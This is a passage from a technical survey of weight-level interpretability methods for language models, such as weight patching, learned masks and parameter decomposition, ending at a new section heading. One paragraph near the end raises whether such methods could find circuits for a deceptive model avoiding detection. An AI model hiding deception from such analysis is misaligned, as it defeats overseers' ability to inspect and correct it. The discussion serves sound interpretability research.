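
Swapping every neuron in turn took about 25 hours for the smallest model and 20 days for the largest, on three graphics processors. Sun and colleagues therefore also used the quick estimate mentioned earlier, weight change times gradient, with the gradient taken in the base model:

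$$F(M_{\text{base}} \text{ with } c \text{ tuned},\, x) - F(M_{\text{base}}, x) \approx \sum_{p \in c} \Delta\theta_p \, \frac{\partial F(M_{\text{base}}, x)}{\partial \theta_p}$$

In the invented model, $w$ changes by 2 and the gradient of $y$ with respect to $w$ is 2, so the estimate is 4, which is exact. In the Llama models, the estimate took under half a minute but was less accurate. Its top 1,000 neurons overlapped with the top 1,000 from exact swapping by 80% in the smallest model, 53% in the 8-billion-parameter model and 49% in the largest. The estimate is good enough to shortlist neurons for exact testing, but in larger models the shortlist will miss many of the neurons that exact swapping ranks highest.

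### Early neurons, routing heads and later neurons

For comparison, Sun and colleagues also patched activations, giving one component of the base model the activation it had in the tuned model on the same prompt. For the capital-letters instruction, activation patching favoured attention heads in the middle layers and neurons near them. Weight Patching favoured neurons in the early layers, and the two methods' lists overlapped little.

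Experiments that removed and restored whole groups also showed the difference. Disabling a few of the heads that activation patching ranked highest badly damaged the behaviour, but copying those heads' tuned weights into the base model restored little of it. Disabling the early neurons that Weight Patching ranked highest did more damage, and copying their tuned weights into the base model restored much more. This is expected if the heads pass on a signal that the neurons produce, like the head in the invented model. The important heads also attended much more to the words of the instruction in the tuned model than in the base model.

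To connect the two groups, Sun and colleagues worked backwards from each of the top 20 heads. They calculated which change in the head's input would most increase the yardstick, then which neurons' weight changes pushed the input that way. In the 3-billion-parameter model, these neurons overlapped with Weight Patching's own list by 35% on average, and by 54% for the best-matching head. The overlap supports the link less strongly than it appears to, because both calculations multiply weight changes by gradients and so favour neurons that tuning changed a lot.

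Beyond the yardstick layer, Sun and colleagues measured how closely the base model's next-token predictions approached the tuned model's. Removing or restoring neurons again had large effects, while restoring heads had little. They conclude that early neurons produce the signal to follow an instruction, middle-layer heads collect and route it, and later neurons turn it into words.

The boundary between "early" and "later" in this account is partly a choice, because it falls at whichever layer is used as the yardstick. The method may also underestimate the contribution of heads. Swapping a neuron replaces all its weights, but swapping a head replaces only its query and output matrices, because in some of the models several heads share key and value matrices. If tuning changed what a head copies by altering its value matrix, the swap would miss that change.

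Removing later neurons weakened the behaviour gradually, roughly in proportion to the number removed. Removing a fairly small group of early neurons made it collapse abruptly, although no single neuron accounted for it. A threshold later in the network may explain this collapse. Suppose ten neurons each add 1 to a head's preference for the instruction, and the head attends to the instruction only if the total exceeds 7.5. Removing two neurons would change nothing, but removing a third would stop the behaviour. The threshold would also affect restoration scores, because copying any one of the ten neurons into the base model would have no effect. Scores for single components can therefore miss a group that stores a behaviour jointly.

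Swapping only one of each neuron's two sets of incoming weights, which together determine its activation, produced a ranking that agreed fairly well with the ranking from swapping whole neurons, whichever set was used. Swapping only the outgoing weights produced a ranking that agreed much less. Instruction tuning therefore seems to have had more effect on when these neurons are active than on what they add.

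The size of a weight's change is a poor guide to its effect, so the fact that tuning changed MLP weights more than attention weights doesn't show which of them carry the behaviour. The swaps are still needed, although comparing sizes would be easier. *Not How Many, But Which* (2026) reports an experiment on Qwen2.5 models trained to solve mathematics problems. Updates to selected weights affected the models' predictions, but updates of about the same size to randomly chosen weights had hardly any effect.

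Changes in activations are no better a guide to which components matter. In *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, Li, Sen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models for sentiment classification, translation and question answering. The layers where attention patterns changed most were largely different from the layers containing the components that edge attribution patching ranked most important.

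### Swapping weights at chosen words

Weight Patching changes a weight at every token position at once, so it cannot show where in a sentence the new weights matter. Nief and colleagues get round this by switching between two models while they process a single sentence. For component $c$ at position $t$, they use

$$\theta_c(t) = \begin{cases} \theta_c^{\text{pretrained}} & \text{if } \gamma_c(t) = 0 \\ \theta_c^{\text{fine-tuned}} & \text{if } \gamma_c(t) = 1 \end{cases}$$

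where $\gamma$ is a plan that the researcher sets in advance.

One study fine-tuned four models on invented facts about which actors had appeared together in made-up films. Each model then had to name the second actor, given a sentence that named the first. Using the fine-tuned weights only at the first actor's name and at the last word before the answer recovered nearly all of the fine-tuned model's accuracy. Using them everywhere else gave accuracy close to zero. In some cases one of the two places was enough. The model can therefore attach the new fact to the name as soon as it reads the name, or retrieve the fact just before answering.

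Nief and colleagues then looked for the weights that retrieve the fact at the last word. Swapping weights between the pretrained and fine-tuned models could not isolate them, because the model had learned the facts and the sentence style together during fine-tuning. So they trained a comparison model on the same kind of sentence, with each pair of actors in one order only. Language models that learn "A starred with B" generally fail to learn "B starred with A", so the comparison model learned the format but not the reversed facts. In Gemma and Llama 3, swapping the attention output matrices and the MLPs in the last quarter of the layers, at the last word only, recovered most of the missing accuracy.

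An earlier study had found that disabling attention harmed factual recall more than disabling MLPs did. The two results are compatible, because disabling attention also stops a model from moving information between words, and both of Nief and colleagues' models could still do that. The models needed the rest of the attention mechanism to produce the answer, but it did not hold the new facts.

Any swap can explain only the difference between two models. In the invented model, the head's weight $u$ scores zero because fine-tuning left it at 2, yet setting it to zero would remove the output. Similarly, the base Llama models already had the weights needed to write capital letters. Weight Patching can find what tuning added so that an instruction triggers this ability, but it cannot find the weights behind the ability itself. To find those, a researcher would need an earlier version of the model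 that lacked the ability, and few developers publish one.

### Learning which single weights to keep

A mask can be trained on a single model, so it does not depend on having a suitable pair. DiscoGP, which Yu, Niu and colleagues (2024), in *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild*, introduced, learns one mask over individual weights and another over the edges between components. Every weight and edge gets a trainable number, which the method turns into a 1 (keep) or a 0 (delete), with some random noise during training. Training minimises

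$$L = L_{\text{faith}} + \lambda_c L_{\text{complete}} + \lambda_s L_{\text{sparse}}$$

The first term is small if the kept parts alone reproduce the full model's answer. The second is small if the deleted parts alone perform at chance. The third is the average share of weights and of edges that the masks keep, and $\lambda_c$ and $\lambda_s$ set the balance between the terms. Unlike Matryoshka's top-$k$ mask, these masks don't keep a fixed number of parts.

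On indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, where guessing between the two names gives 50%, the results were:

| Masks on | Accuracy of kept parts | Weights kept | Edges kept | Accuracy of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights only | 98.4% | 1.87% | 100% | 50.0% |
| Edges only | 100% | 100% | 2.97% | 57.5% |
| Both | 100% | 1.79% | 2.03% | 49.2% |

A weight mask alone removes 98% of the weights but leaves some in almost every component, so the graph of connections between components is no simpler than before. Masking the edges of this graph as well makes it smaller without reducing accuracy.

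DiscoGP sets deleted parts to zero, whereas many circuit methods give them values from a counterpart prompt. Yu and colleagues argue that zeroing is the stricter test. On this task, the vectors passing along the edges hardly changed when they switched to the counterpart prompt, with an average cosine similarity of 0.996 (1 would mean the same direction). A circuit tested by patching therefore still receives most of its usual input from the deleted parts. When Yu and colleagues set everything outside a circuit found by patching to zero, the circuit's accuracy fell to 51.6%. This shows that the circuit cannot work alone, but not that it was wrong, since it was meant to explain one contrast while the rest of the model ran normally.

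Yu and colleagues also compared the masks for different tasks. The masks for two tasks on matching a pronoun to an earlier noun, one by gender and one by number, shared 18% of their edges but only 0.9% of their weights. Yu and colleagues suggest that weights store task-specific information, while edges direct the steps that similar tasks share. This is plausible, but testing it requires knowing how much two masks for the same task overlap, and that overlap is low.

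### Subnetworks that the model may not use

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, ran DiscoGP's edge mask repeatedly on the same tasks in GPT-2, with an added penalty for reusing edges from earlier runs. For indirect object identification, they found two circuits, of 1,158 and 1,289 edges, that each got every answer right. The circuits shared only 96 edges, compared with about 46 for two random sets of the same sizes. In 20 runs without the penalty, the circuits used 6,560 different edges in total, and only 20 of these appeared in every run. For the pronoun tasks, two circuits for the same task shared 5–6% of their edges, less than the 18% that Yu and colleagues found between different tasks. The penalty makes this comparison unfair, but the result still casts doubt on drawing strong conclusions from the overlap between masks.

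Chen, Jin and colleagues conclude that a model has many mechanisms for one task and that all of them are active in normal use. The results could also mean that the mask assembles a working circuit from parts the model normally uses differently. The completeness test doesn't show which explanation is right. Removing the first circuit reduced accuracy to 46%, even though 93% of the second circuit's edges were still in place. Either the 96 shared edges are essential, or the other remaining edges interfere with the second circuit when it is not isolated.

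A 2026 study of speech models gives clearer evidence that masks can build new abilities. Wei, Dunbar and Penn (2026), in *Sparse Weight and Edge Circuit Discovery in Transformer-based Acoustic Models*, applied DiscoGP to two models that turn recordings into vectors, HuBERT and Wav2Vec 2.0. They trained a small classifier on the vectors and then searched for circuits. As a control, they ran the same search on a network with random weights and a random classifier. The accuracies on new recordings for Wav2Vec 2.0 were:

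| Task | Full model | Circuit | Weights kept | Circuit in a random network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 vowels | 55.3% | 85.6% | 3.1% | 74.3% |
| 24 consonants | 48.1% | 81.2% | 3.9% | 57.6% |
| 11 keyword classes | 89.8% | 94.1% | 2.7% | 78.1% |
| 4 emotions | 59.6% | 64.0% | 1.2% | 58.5% |

The vowel circuit is 30 points more accurate than the full model. This is a flaw in an explanation of how the full model classifies vowels, because a faithful circuit should make the same mistakes. Wei and colleagues offer two reasons for the improvement. The mask has a trainable number for every weight, so searching for a circuit is a form of training, and deleting weights may remove noise.

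The search found a circuit in the random network that recognised vowels with 74% accuracy, even though the network had learned nothing about speech and guessing would give about 7%. The real model's circuit scored 11 points higher, which Wei and colleagues attribute to structure the model had learned. That is a reasonable reading, but it makes a mask's accuracy hard to interpret until we know what the same search achieves on random weights. HuBERT's results were less dramatic. Its vowel circuit scored 89.2%, against 79.8% for the full model and 77.3% for a random network, and its keyword circuit did worse than the full model.

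The choice of training target may also make masks more consistent. Chen, Jin and colleagues tested another mask method on indirect object identification. The least similar pair of circuits shared only 6% of their edges when the mask was trained to get the right answer, and 34% when it was trained to reproduce the model's probabilities for the whole vocabulary. Yu and colleagues reject the second target because it penalises a circuit for lacking abilities irrelevant to the task. But those extra demands also make it harder for the mask to create a solution that the original model doesn't use. Chen, Jin and colleagues tested only edges, about 32,500 of them. A mask over GPT-2's roughly 85 million non-embedding weights can be set in far more ways, so we should expect it to be at least as inconsistent.

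### Masking the change between two checkpoints

Matryoshka Attribution combines a learned mask with a pair of models. Let $\theta_b$ be the base weights and $\theta_s$ the weights of another checkpoint, a saved version of the same model. Arora, Acharya and colleagues run the model with

$$\theta^* = \theta_b + \alpha \odot (\theta_s - \theta_b)$$

where $\odot$ multiplies each weight's change by its own mask value. If a weight is 0.50 in the base and 0.80 in the other checkpoint, a mask value of 0.25 gives 0.575. With every mask value at 0 or every value at 1, the result is one of the two original models. Deleting everything with DiscoGP's mask instead leaves an empty network.

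The gradient with respect to a mask value is the weight's change times the weight's gradient. Weight Patching's quick estimate uses the same product but calculates it only at the base model. Matryoshka calculates it thousands of times at different mixtures of the two models, so it can account for weights that matter only in combination, such as the ten neurons behind a threshold.

Judging a behaviour such as refusing a request requires a whole answer, so Arora, Acharya and colleagues trained the mask by reinforcement learning. At each step, the mixed model wrote several answers to each prompt, and another language model graded them. The update then raised the scores of the parts that made the better answers more likely. After training, they transferred only the highest-ranked changes, in full. They used this method to find the 1% of weights behind refusals in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

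Like a swap, the mask can only be used to explain differences between the checkpoints. Because the mask is optimised for a score, the resulting mixture may score well for reasons that play no part in either original model.

### How many numbers make one unit

In Matryoshka's checkpoint experiments, the mask does not choose individual weights. It gives one value to each row of a weight matrix, which has 4,096 numbers in Llama 3.1 8B. Most "weight-level" results are about groups like this:

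| Method and model | Unit | Weights per unit |
|---|---|---|
| DiscoGP, GPT-2 small | One weight | 1 |
| Matryoshka, Llama 3.1 8B | One row of a matrix | 4,096 |
| Weight Patching, Llama 3.2 3B | All weights of one neuron | 9,216 |
| Weight Patching, Llama 3.2 3B | Query and output weights of one head | 786,432 |
| Dynamic weight grafting, GPT-2 XL | One whole matrix | 2.6 million or more |

A small percentage or count can represent many weights, depending on the unit. Restoring 1% of Llama 3.1 8B changes about 80 million weights, or roughly 20,000 rows. DiscoGP's masks for the pronoun tasks and similar tests of grammatical agreement kept 3.1% of GPT-2 small's weights, or about 2.6 million. The verb-agreement circuit in Llama 3.1 8B has 200 neurons with 12,288 weights each, so it could include almost as many weights as DiscoGP's masks kept, up to 2.5 million.

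A neuron's weights work together, so swapping them as a block keeps the neuron intact, whereas a mask over single weights can reduce a neuron to a few connections and give it a role it never had in the original model. A row-level mask is a compromise that scores a neuron's two sets of incoming weights and its set of outgoing weights separately, so it could be used to check the finding that instruction tuning mainly changed the incoming weights.

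A block's score measures the combined effect of its weights, so it can't show which of them matter. If tuning changed only 50 of a neuron's 9,216 weights in a way that matters, swapping the whole neuron would give the same result as if all of them mattered. Single weights, rows and neurons also follow the layout of the model's matrices, but training may spread one change thinly across thousands of rows. No short list of rows will then contain the change, and a researcher has to divide the matrix differently, for example into rank-one parts.

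## Splitting weight matrices into simpler parts

A single weight is a poor unit because a trained matrix does several jobs at once, and every job can use every entry. An invented matrix with two inputs and two outputs shows the problem:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 3 & -1 \\ -1 & 3 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 2 & -2 \\ -2 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

The matrix of ones responds to the sum of the two inputs, and the other matrix on the right responds to their difference. For the input (1, 1), the sum part gives (2, 2) and the difference part gives zero. For (1, −1), the sum part gives zero and the difference part gives (4, −4). Each of these inputs uses only one part, but every entry of the matrix on the left combines both. If we set its top-right entry to zero, the outputs become (3, 2) and (3, −4), so both are wrong. No mask over single entries can preserve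 the output of one part while removing that of the other.

Both parts have rank one, which means that each is a column vector $u$ times a row vector $v^\top$. The part takes the dot product of the input with $v$ and writes that multiple of $u$. The difference part, for example, reads along (1, −1) and writes along (2, −2). Parameter decomposition writes every weight matrix as a sum of such parts, called subcomponents:

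$$W \approx \sum_c u_c v_c^\top$$

A matrix can be split like this in infinitely many ways, and the difficulty is choosing one that reflects how the network works. One way is to divide an MLP's output matrix by neuron, since each neuron's outgoing weights form a rank-one part that depends only on that neuron's activation. Another is the singular value decomposition, but it gives no more parts than the matrix has rows or columns, and it doesn't depend on what later layers do with the matrix's output. Parameter decomposition allows more subcomponents than rows or columns, so it can separate computations whose directions overlap in superposition.

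### From toy networks to a language model

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, January 2025) proposed three requirements. The parts should add up to the original weights, the network should need as few of them as possible on any one input, and each part should be as simple as possible. Suppose a network stores the fact that the sky is blue along one direction in the space of all its weights. Removing that direction should spoil answers that use the fact without changing anything else the network does.

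Attribution-based parameter decomposition uses gradients to score every part on each input, keeps a fixed number of top-scoring parts, and trains those to reproduce the network's output. It recovered the known mechanisms of three toy networks, including one that computed more functions than it had neurons. But each part was as large as the whole network, so splitting 28 million weights into 10,000 parts would take 280 billion numbers.

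*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, June 2025) identified two further faults in the older method. It worked only if the researcher guessed the number of active parts almost exactly, and it relied on gradient scores, which are often poor estimates of causal effect. The stochastic version uses rank-one subcomponents, which take far less memory, and trains small networks to predict which subcomponents are needed for each input. It tests these predictions by weakening the other subcomponents by random amounts. This succeeded on networks that the older method could hardly handle, though they were still toy networks.

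In a transformer, the same word can matter at one position and not at another. Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, therefore let the predictions depend on the surrounding words. They decomposed GPT-2 small on two sentences, "Kobe Bryant plays the sport of basketball" and "Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf", and found 96 active subcomponents. Suppressing one or two of these in the first MLP layer sharply reduced the probability of the right sport for one athlete but hardly changed it for the other. With only two sentences, most of the decomposition is unused, and training can add new computation to the unused parts. Christensen and Smith changed the training to discourage this.

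In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) then decomposed a whole small language model with adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD). They had found that random weakening was too lenient, because a deliberate search on a decomposition trained that way could remove supposedly unneeded subcomponents in ways that made the model's predictions worse than random.

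### Two parts that cancel

The simplest test of a claim that some parts are unimportant is to remove them all together. Suppose three parts of an invented model contribute 5, −5 and 2 to its output:

| Removed | Output |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 |
| Both the 5 and the −5 | 2 |
| Only the 5 | −3 |
| Only the −5 | 7 |
| Half of the 5 | −0.5 |

The model's output depends heavily on each part of the cancelling pair while the other is present. Removing both together doesn't change the output, so this test would rate both as unimportant. The remaining rows show the dependence because they remove one part without the other, or only some of a part.

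In an extreme case, a decomposition can pass the simple test while having nothing to do with how the model works. Suppose we invent a separate set of weights for each training example, chosen only to give the right output on that example, and mark all the other sets as unimportant for that example. We then add one more part, never marked important, so that the parts sum to the original weights. Removing everything unimportant leaves the right output on every training example, although the decomposition is only a lookup table. It fails if some of the other sets are left in.

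VPD therefore requires the output to stay the same when we wholly or partly remove any combination of unimportant subcomponents. This also lets us combine explanations. If one group of subcomponents explains the model's answer to one prompt and another group explains its answer to a second, a model with both groups switched on should answer both prompts correctly.

### Training the decomposition

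VPD leaves the original model unchanged and trains the subcomponents together with a second network that predicts their importance. Each training step goes as follows:

1. The importance network reads the model's activations and gives every subcomponent a causal importance $g$ between 0 and 1 at every token position.
2. Each subcomponent receives a mask $m = g + (1 - g)\,r$, where $r$ is a number between 0 and 1. At $g = 1$ the mask is always 1, at $g = 0$ it can be anything, and at $g = 0.6$ it lies between 0.6 and 1.
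3. The model runs with each subcomponent multiplied by its mask, using random values of $r$.
4. It runs again with values of $r$ that an adversary, a separate optimisation, has adjusted to make the output as wrong as possible.
5. Gradient descent updates the subcomponents and the importance network to reduce the total loss.

An adversary finds errors that random masks almost never reveal. Suppose 100 subcomponents have an importance of zero, and half of them contribute 0.1 each to an output while the other half contribute −0.1 each, so together they cancel. Random masks typically shift the output by about 0.3, while an adversary that keeps every positive subcomponent and removes every negative one shifts it by 5.

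The same example shows why the adversary needs limits. In a network with superposition, the circuits that a prompt does not use still add a little noise, which normally averages out. An unrestricted adversary could make this noise add up instead, so that a sensible decomposition looks broken. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore make the adversary use the same values of $r$ for a whole batch of texts during evaluation, which limits it to faults that recur. During training they use an adversary that needs less computation. It keeps its masks from one batch to the next and improves them by three steps on each batch.

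The loss has five terms, which correspond to four aims:

| Aim | What the loss penalises |
|---|---|
| Subcomponents add up to the original weights | The size of whatever the subcomponents leave over |
| Few are needed on any input | High importance values |
| Any permitted ablation preserves the output | Changes in the output under random masks |
| Any permitted ablation preserves the output | Changes in the output under adversarial masks |
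| Each subcomponent is simple | Subcomponents that are important too often |

The changes in the output are measured by KL divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical and larger the further apart they are. Any part of the weights that the subcomponents don't account for is treated as one more part with an importance of zero, so the adversary may also switch it on or off.

The penalty on importance $g$ is the sum of $g^p$ over all subcomponents and positions. The exponent $p$ falls from 2 to 0.4 during training. An importance of 0.1 adds 0.01 to the penalty at the start but 0.40 at the end, which pushes small values to zero.

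Having rank one does not guarantee that a subcomponent is simple. In some decompositions, Bushnaq and colleagues saw subcomponents with two unrelated jobs, one for strongly positive activations and one for strongly negative ones, much like the two poles that Cammarata describes in neurons. The last term in the table is meant to separate such jobs. If $n_c$ is the sum of $g^p$ for subcomponent $c$ over a batch, the penalty is proportional to

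$$\sum_c n_c \log_2(1 + n_c)$$

A subcomponent that is fully important at eight positions has a penalty of 8 × log₂ 9, or 25.4. Two subcomponents that are each important at four of those positions have a combined penalty of 18.6, so splitting the jobs between them lowers the total. The ordinary importance penalty is 8 in both cases. Bushnaq and colleagues offer a partial justification for the formula from information theory, but they say that they chose it largely because it worked, and that nobody has a general measure of how simple a subcomponent is.

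This takes a lot of computation. Training ran for 400,000 steps and about 13 billion tokens, a quarter of the number used to train the original model. Based on its published dimensions, the importance network has about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the model it helps to explain.

### What the decomposition preserves

The model had four layers and 67 million parameters. Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed its 24 attention and MLP matrices, which hold 28 million weights, and left out the matrices that turn tokens into vectors and vectors into predictions. They started with 38,912 subcomponents. About 10,000 were still alive after training, meaning that their average importance exceeded one millionth. On average, 205 subcomponents had non-zero importance at each token position, about 2% of the live ones. Each subcomponent contains 1,536 numbers if it belongs to an attention matrix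 and 3,840 if it belongs to an MLP matrix. These 205 therefore contain 300,000 to 800,000 numbers, or 1–3% as many as the original matrices.

The decomposition reproduces the model closely when everything is switched on, and less closely when the masks remove more:

| Version of the model | Loss | Share of original training with the same loss |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents on, leftover removed | 2.72 | 82% |
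| Random masks | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The last column applies the standard Bushnaq had earlier used to criticise sparse autoencoders. With only the important subcomponents on, the model predicts text no better than it did after about a tenth of its training, so the short explanations leave out much of what it learned late in training. An autoencoder for GPT-4 also scored 10%, but it replaced only one layer, while VPD replaces every layer. The models differ too much in size and training for a fair comparison.

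When an adversary chooses how to remove "unimportant" subcomponents, the divergence from the original model grows with the length of the search, from 0.83 after 20 steps to 3.8 after 80 and 25 after 160. A uniform model, which gives all 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary the same probability, would have a divergence of at most 10.8. Removing only "unimportant" subcomponents can therefore make the model much worse than a uniform one.

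Bushnaq and colleagues do not want complete robustness, for the reason the 100 small parts illustrate, but they think a better decomposition could be substantially more robust than this one. They have no firm answer to how much robustness is enough, but suggest that a decomposition should withstand the ablations researchers are likely to make when they study or edit the model. This standard is reasonable for someone who plans to remove a few known subcomponents, but less reassuring for anyone who wants to combine thousands of explanations into an account of the whole model, which is what the strict requirement was meant to support.

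### Transcoders and repeated runs

In their main comparison, Bushnaq and colleagues replaced all four MLP layers with either VPD subcomponents or transcoder features. VPD raised the loss less than the transcoders did for the same number of active parts, whether the team counted parts per matrix, parts per MLP layer or individual parameters. However, the team had trained VPD to reproduce the model's final output, but had trained the transcoders to reproduce only the output of each MLP layer.

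When they trained the transcoders on the final output too, VPD's clear lead disappeared. The result then depended on what each transcoder received as input. It could read the original model's activations, or activations that already contained the errors of earlier transcoders. The increases in loss were:

| Method | Run on original activations | Run on activations with earlier errors |
|---|---|---|
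| Transcoders trained on original activations | 0.18 at best | 2.9–3.5 |
| Transcoders trained on activations with errors | 1.6–2.2 | 0.32 at best |
| VPD | 0.32–0.42 | 0.32–0.42 |

Transcoders match or outperform VPD in the setting they were trained for, but do far worse in the other setting. They seem to learn to correct one another's errors, which lowers the loss but does not describe the original MLP layers. VPD's stability is an advantage for explaining the model, though a smaller one than the first comparison suggested.

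VPD also appears to avoid the problem that the number of features depends on how many a researcher provides. Across an eightfold range of capacity, VPD used between 6,500 and 7,000 subcomponents, while the number of transcoder features grew almost in proportion to capacity. Masking keeps VPD's number stable because, if training split one job among many narrow subcomponents, random masks would switch on several at once and their combined output would be too large.

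Different training runs can find different subcomponents even when the number of subcomponents is stable. Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the training with different random seeds and matched each subcomponent to its nearest counterpart in another run. The average cosine similarity was 0.48 for the write vectors and 0.52 for the read vectors, compared with 0.13 before training. Per-layer transcoders trained in the usual way reached 0.81.

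This weakens another of their results. They report that only 2.7% of subcomponents in a small decomposition had more than one match in a large one, compared with 57% of features in per-layer transcoders, and take this as further evidence that VPD does not split features. But a match required a similarity above 0.5, and the average subcomponent's similarity to even its nearest counterpart is lower than that, so few could have had two matches. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a network may have many equally valid decompositions. If so, a subcomponent's score depends on which decomposition the researcher uses.

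### From "princess" to "her"

Bushnaq and colleagues used VPD to trace how the model continues "The princess lost" with "her", which it gives a probability of 0.586. Because even a short prompt uses hundreds of subcomponents, the researchers kept the subcomponents fixed and trained new importance values for this one prediction, again with random and adversarial masks. This left 150 subcomponents, counted separately at each token position.

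To connect them, they scored the direct influence of each subcomponent $s$ on each later subcomponent $t$:

$$\text{score}_{s \to t} = \frac{\partial a_t}{\partial a_s}\, a_s\, g_s$$

Here $a$ is the subcomponent's activation, the dot product of its read vector with its input. The gradient excludes routes through other subcomponents, and the importance $g_s$ removes sources that the prediction does not need. Without $g_s$, the formula is input times gradient for a single edge.

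The strongest path to the prediction "her" starts at "princess". Two subcomponents of the first MLP layer respond to the word and pass their output to the value matrix of the last attention layer. That layer moves the information to "lost", where an output subcomponent raises the probability of "her". Ablating this output subcomponent in the original model changes the top prediction to "his". The key and query subcomponents involved are active on nearly every token, so the model seems to retrieve the gender by generally attending to the previous word rather than by attending specifically to a noun.

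Another route starts at "lost". Subcomponents in the first MLP layer respond to verbs and feed a pair in the third layer, which favours pronouns that can follow a verb. One of the pair responds to verbs based on context. In "I'd like to do something like this", it is important at the first "like", which is a verb, but has zero importance at the second, which is not. Some subcomponents have less clear roles. One on the route from "princess" responds to both women's names and scientific text.

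Bushnaq and colleagues then repeated the pruning without random or adversarial masks, so that a subcomponent only had to be removable together with all the other unimportant ones. Just six survived, nearly all from the two routes above. The probability of "her" shows the difference between the two circuits:

| Circuit | Importance values as masks | Random masks | Adversarial masks |
|---|---|---|---|
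| 150 subcomponents | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |
| 6 subcomponents | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |

The six parts work only if nothing else interferes, because they do nothing to suppress routes that favour other words. They still look like an excellent explanation by the usual test. They give "her" a higher probability than the original model's 0.586, partly because the pruning rewarded a high probability and not a match with that figure, and they also give the right answer for "The lady lost". The larger circuit is more trustworthy, although it also loses some of the probability under attack, and nobody has explained most of its 150 parts.

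A second example tested directly which kind of mask better matches the original model. The model correctly closes the angle bracket in "< u , v" with a probability of 0.547. Ablating the second attention layer's output subcomponents at "v" in the original model lowers this to 0.015. Removing them from the circuit gives a similar 0.021 under adversarial masks, but leaves the probability at about 1 when the importance values themselves serve as masks. Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that circuits found with learned masks and no adversary, which include DiscoGP's and most others in the literature, probably leave out much of the computation. The speech circuits that outperformed the full model are consistent with this conclusion, although one small model is weak evidence about a whole literature.

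For the prompt "The prince lost", pruning without an adversary again gives six subcomponents, which respond to both male and female contexts. When the model runs on the princess prompt with only these six, it predicts "his". The male pronoun therefore seems to be the default, which the female route overrides.

### Behaviours that are rare, or that never stop

One public objection to VPD is that it looks for parts that matter on only a few tokens, while the circuits most worth understanding may be active much of the time. The objector gave the example of circuits for a deceptive character trying not to get caught, which might be active on one token in 10,000 of ordinary training text, but on far more in a model that later training had made deceptive.

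One of VPD's developers replied that the method can find parts that are almost always active, and pointed to the model's habit of attending to the previous token. In an attention layer, the score between position $t$ and an earlier position $s$ is a sum over pairs of query and key subcomponents:

$$\text{score}_{t,s} = \sum_{c,\,c'} (v_c \cdot x_t)\,\big(u_c^\top R_{t-s}\, u_{c'}\big)\,(v_{c'} \cdot x_s)$$

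The matrix $R_{t-s}$ encodes the distance between the two positions. A single pair of query and key subcomponents accounts for much of the attention to recent tokens in the second layer. The query subcomponent is important on 96.7% of tokens and the key subcomponent on 99.8%. The pair works across several attention heads, and removing its contribution destroys the attention to recent tokens in all of them. Scoring each head separately would have divided this mechanism into several.

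The developer conceded that VPD would struggle if many circuits in one layer all ran on every token. In theory, it should still separate two frequently used circuits unless the model always uses them together, because separating them lowers the loss. It is unknown whether current training would achieve this. Rare circuits look like less of a problem, since a circuit that runs on one token in 10,000 is active a hundred times as often as a subcomponent must be to count as alive. But the decomposition has to include text on which the circuit runs, and Bushnaq and colleagues used only general training text. If later training had changed a model's behaviour, a researcher would need to decompose the changed model on text that brings out the new behaviour.

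### A cheaper split with few connections

The amount of training is the main obstacle to using VPD on large models. Yan, Huang and colleagues (August 2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, avoid most of it by asking for something different. They approximate each matrix as a product of two matrices that consist mostly of zeros:

$$\min_{A,\,B}\; \mathbb{E}\,\lVert hW - hAB \rVert^2 \quad \text{with at most } K \text{ non-zero entries in } A \text{ and } B$$

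Here $h$ is a row of activations from a small sample of text. Column $i$ of $A$ and row $i$ of $B$ again form a rank-one part, but this one reads from only some input coordinates and writes to only some output coordinates. VPD limits how many subcomponents an input uses, but a typical subcomponent connects to every coordinate. Sparse Weight Decomposition instead limits the connections and uses all its parts on every input. It needs no importance network, because the fitting alternates between $A$ and $B$ one matrix at a time.

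Yan and colleagues replaced one MLP matrix of GPT-2 small with simpler parts and needed only a few thousand tokens to bring the loss close to the original, while transcoders and a form of VPD needed about a million. They then ranked the parts by gradient scores on four tasks, including indirect object identification, and kept the best as a circuit. Their circuits had fewer connections than the other methods' circuits with the same effect on the task. The result also held for one matrix of Qwen3.5-27B, which is about 400 times the size of the model that VPD decomposed.

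The comparison favours Sparse Weight Decomposition in two ways. It counts connections, which the method limits by design, although the method's circuits usually had fewer parts as well. It also uses a variant of VPD trained to reproduce the matrix's own output, because the original VPD never came close enough to GPT-2's predictions in this setting. The tests hold all the excluded parts at their average values together, and a pair of parts that cancel each other out can pass this kind of test. Yan and colleagues did not try adversarial combinations.

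Replacing all 48 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 small was harder, because the errors of successive layers add up. With about a third of the original number of weights, the loss was 3.90. Retraining the non-zero entries on another 16 million tokens lowered it to 3.44, slightly better than a model with the same number of weights trained from scratch on 2.9 billion tokens. Retraining takes little compute and gives a sparse model that performs well, but the retrained weights no longer add up to approximately the original ones. A circuit in the retrained model may therefore explain that model better than it explains GPT-2.

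The method can also run without any text, by fitting $AB$ directly to the matrix $W$. With 75% fewer non-zero entries than $W$, this version approximated the original weights with a relative error of 0.37, against 0.42 for the version fitted to activations. But its predictions were worse, because it used some of its limited connections on directions that the model's activations rarely take.

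## Explaining single weights

Yan and colleagues made the matrices of an already trained model sparse. A developer can also force most weights to zero during training, so that each neuron has only a few connections. When a neuron has nine incoming weights instead of thousands, it is reasonable to ask what each one is for.

### Training with most weights at zero

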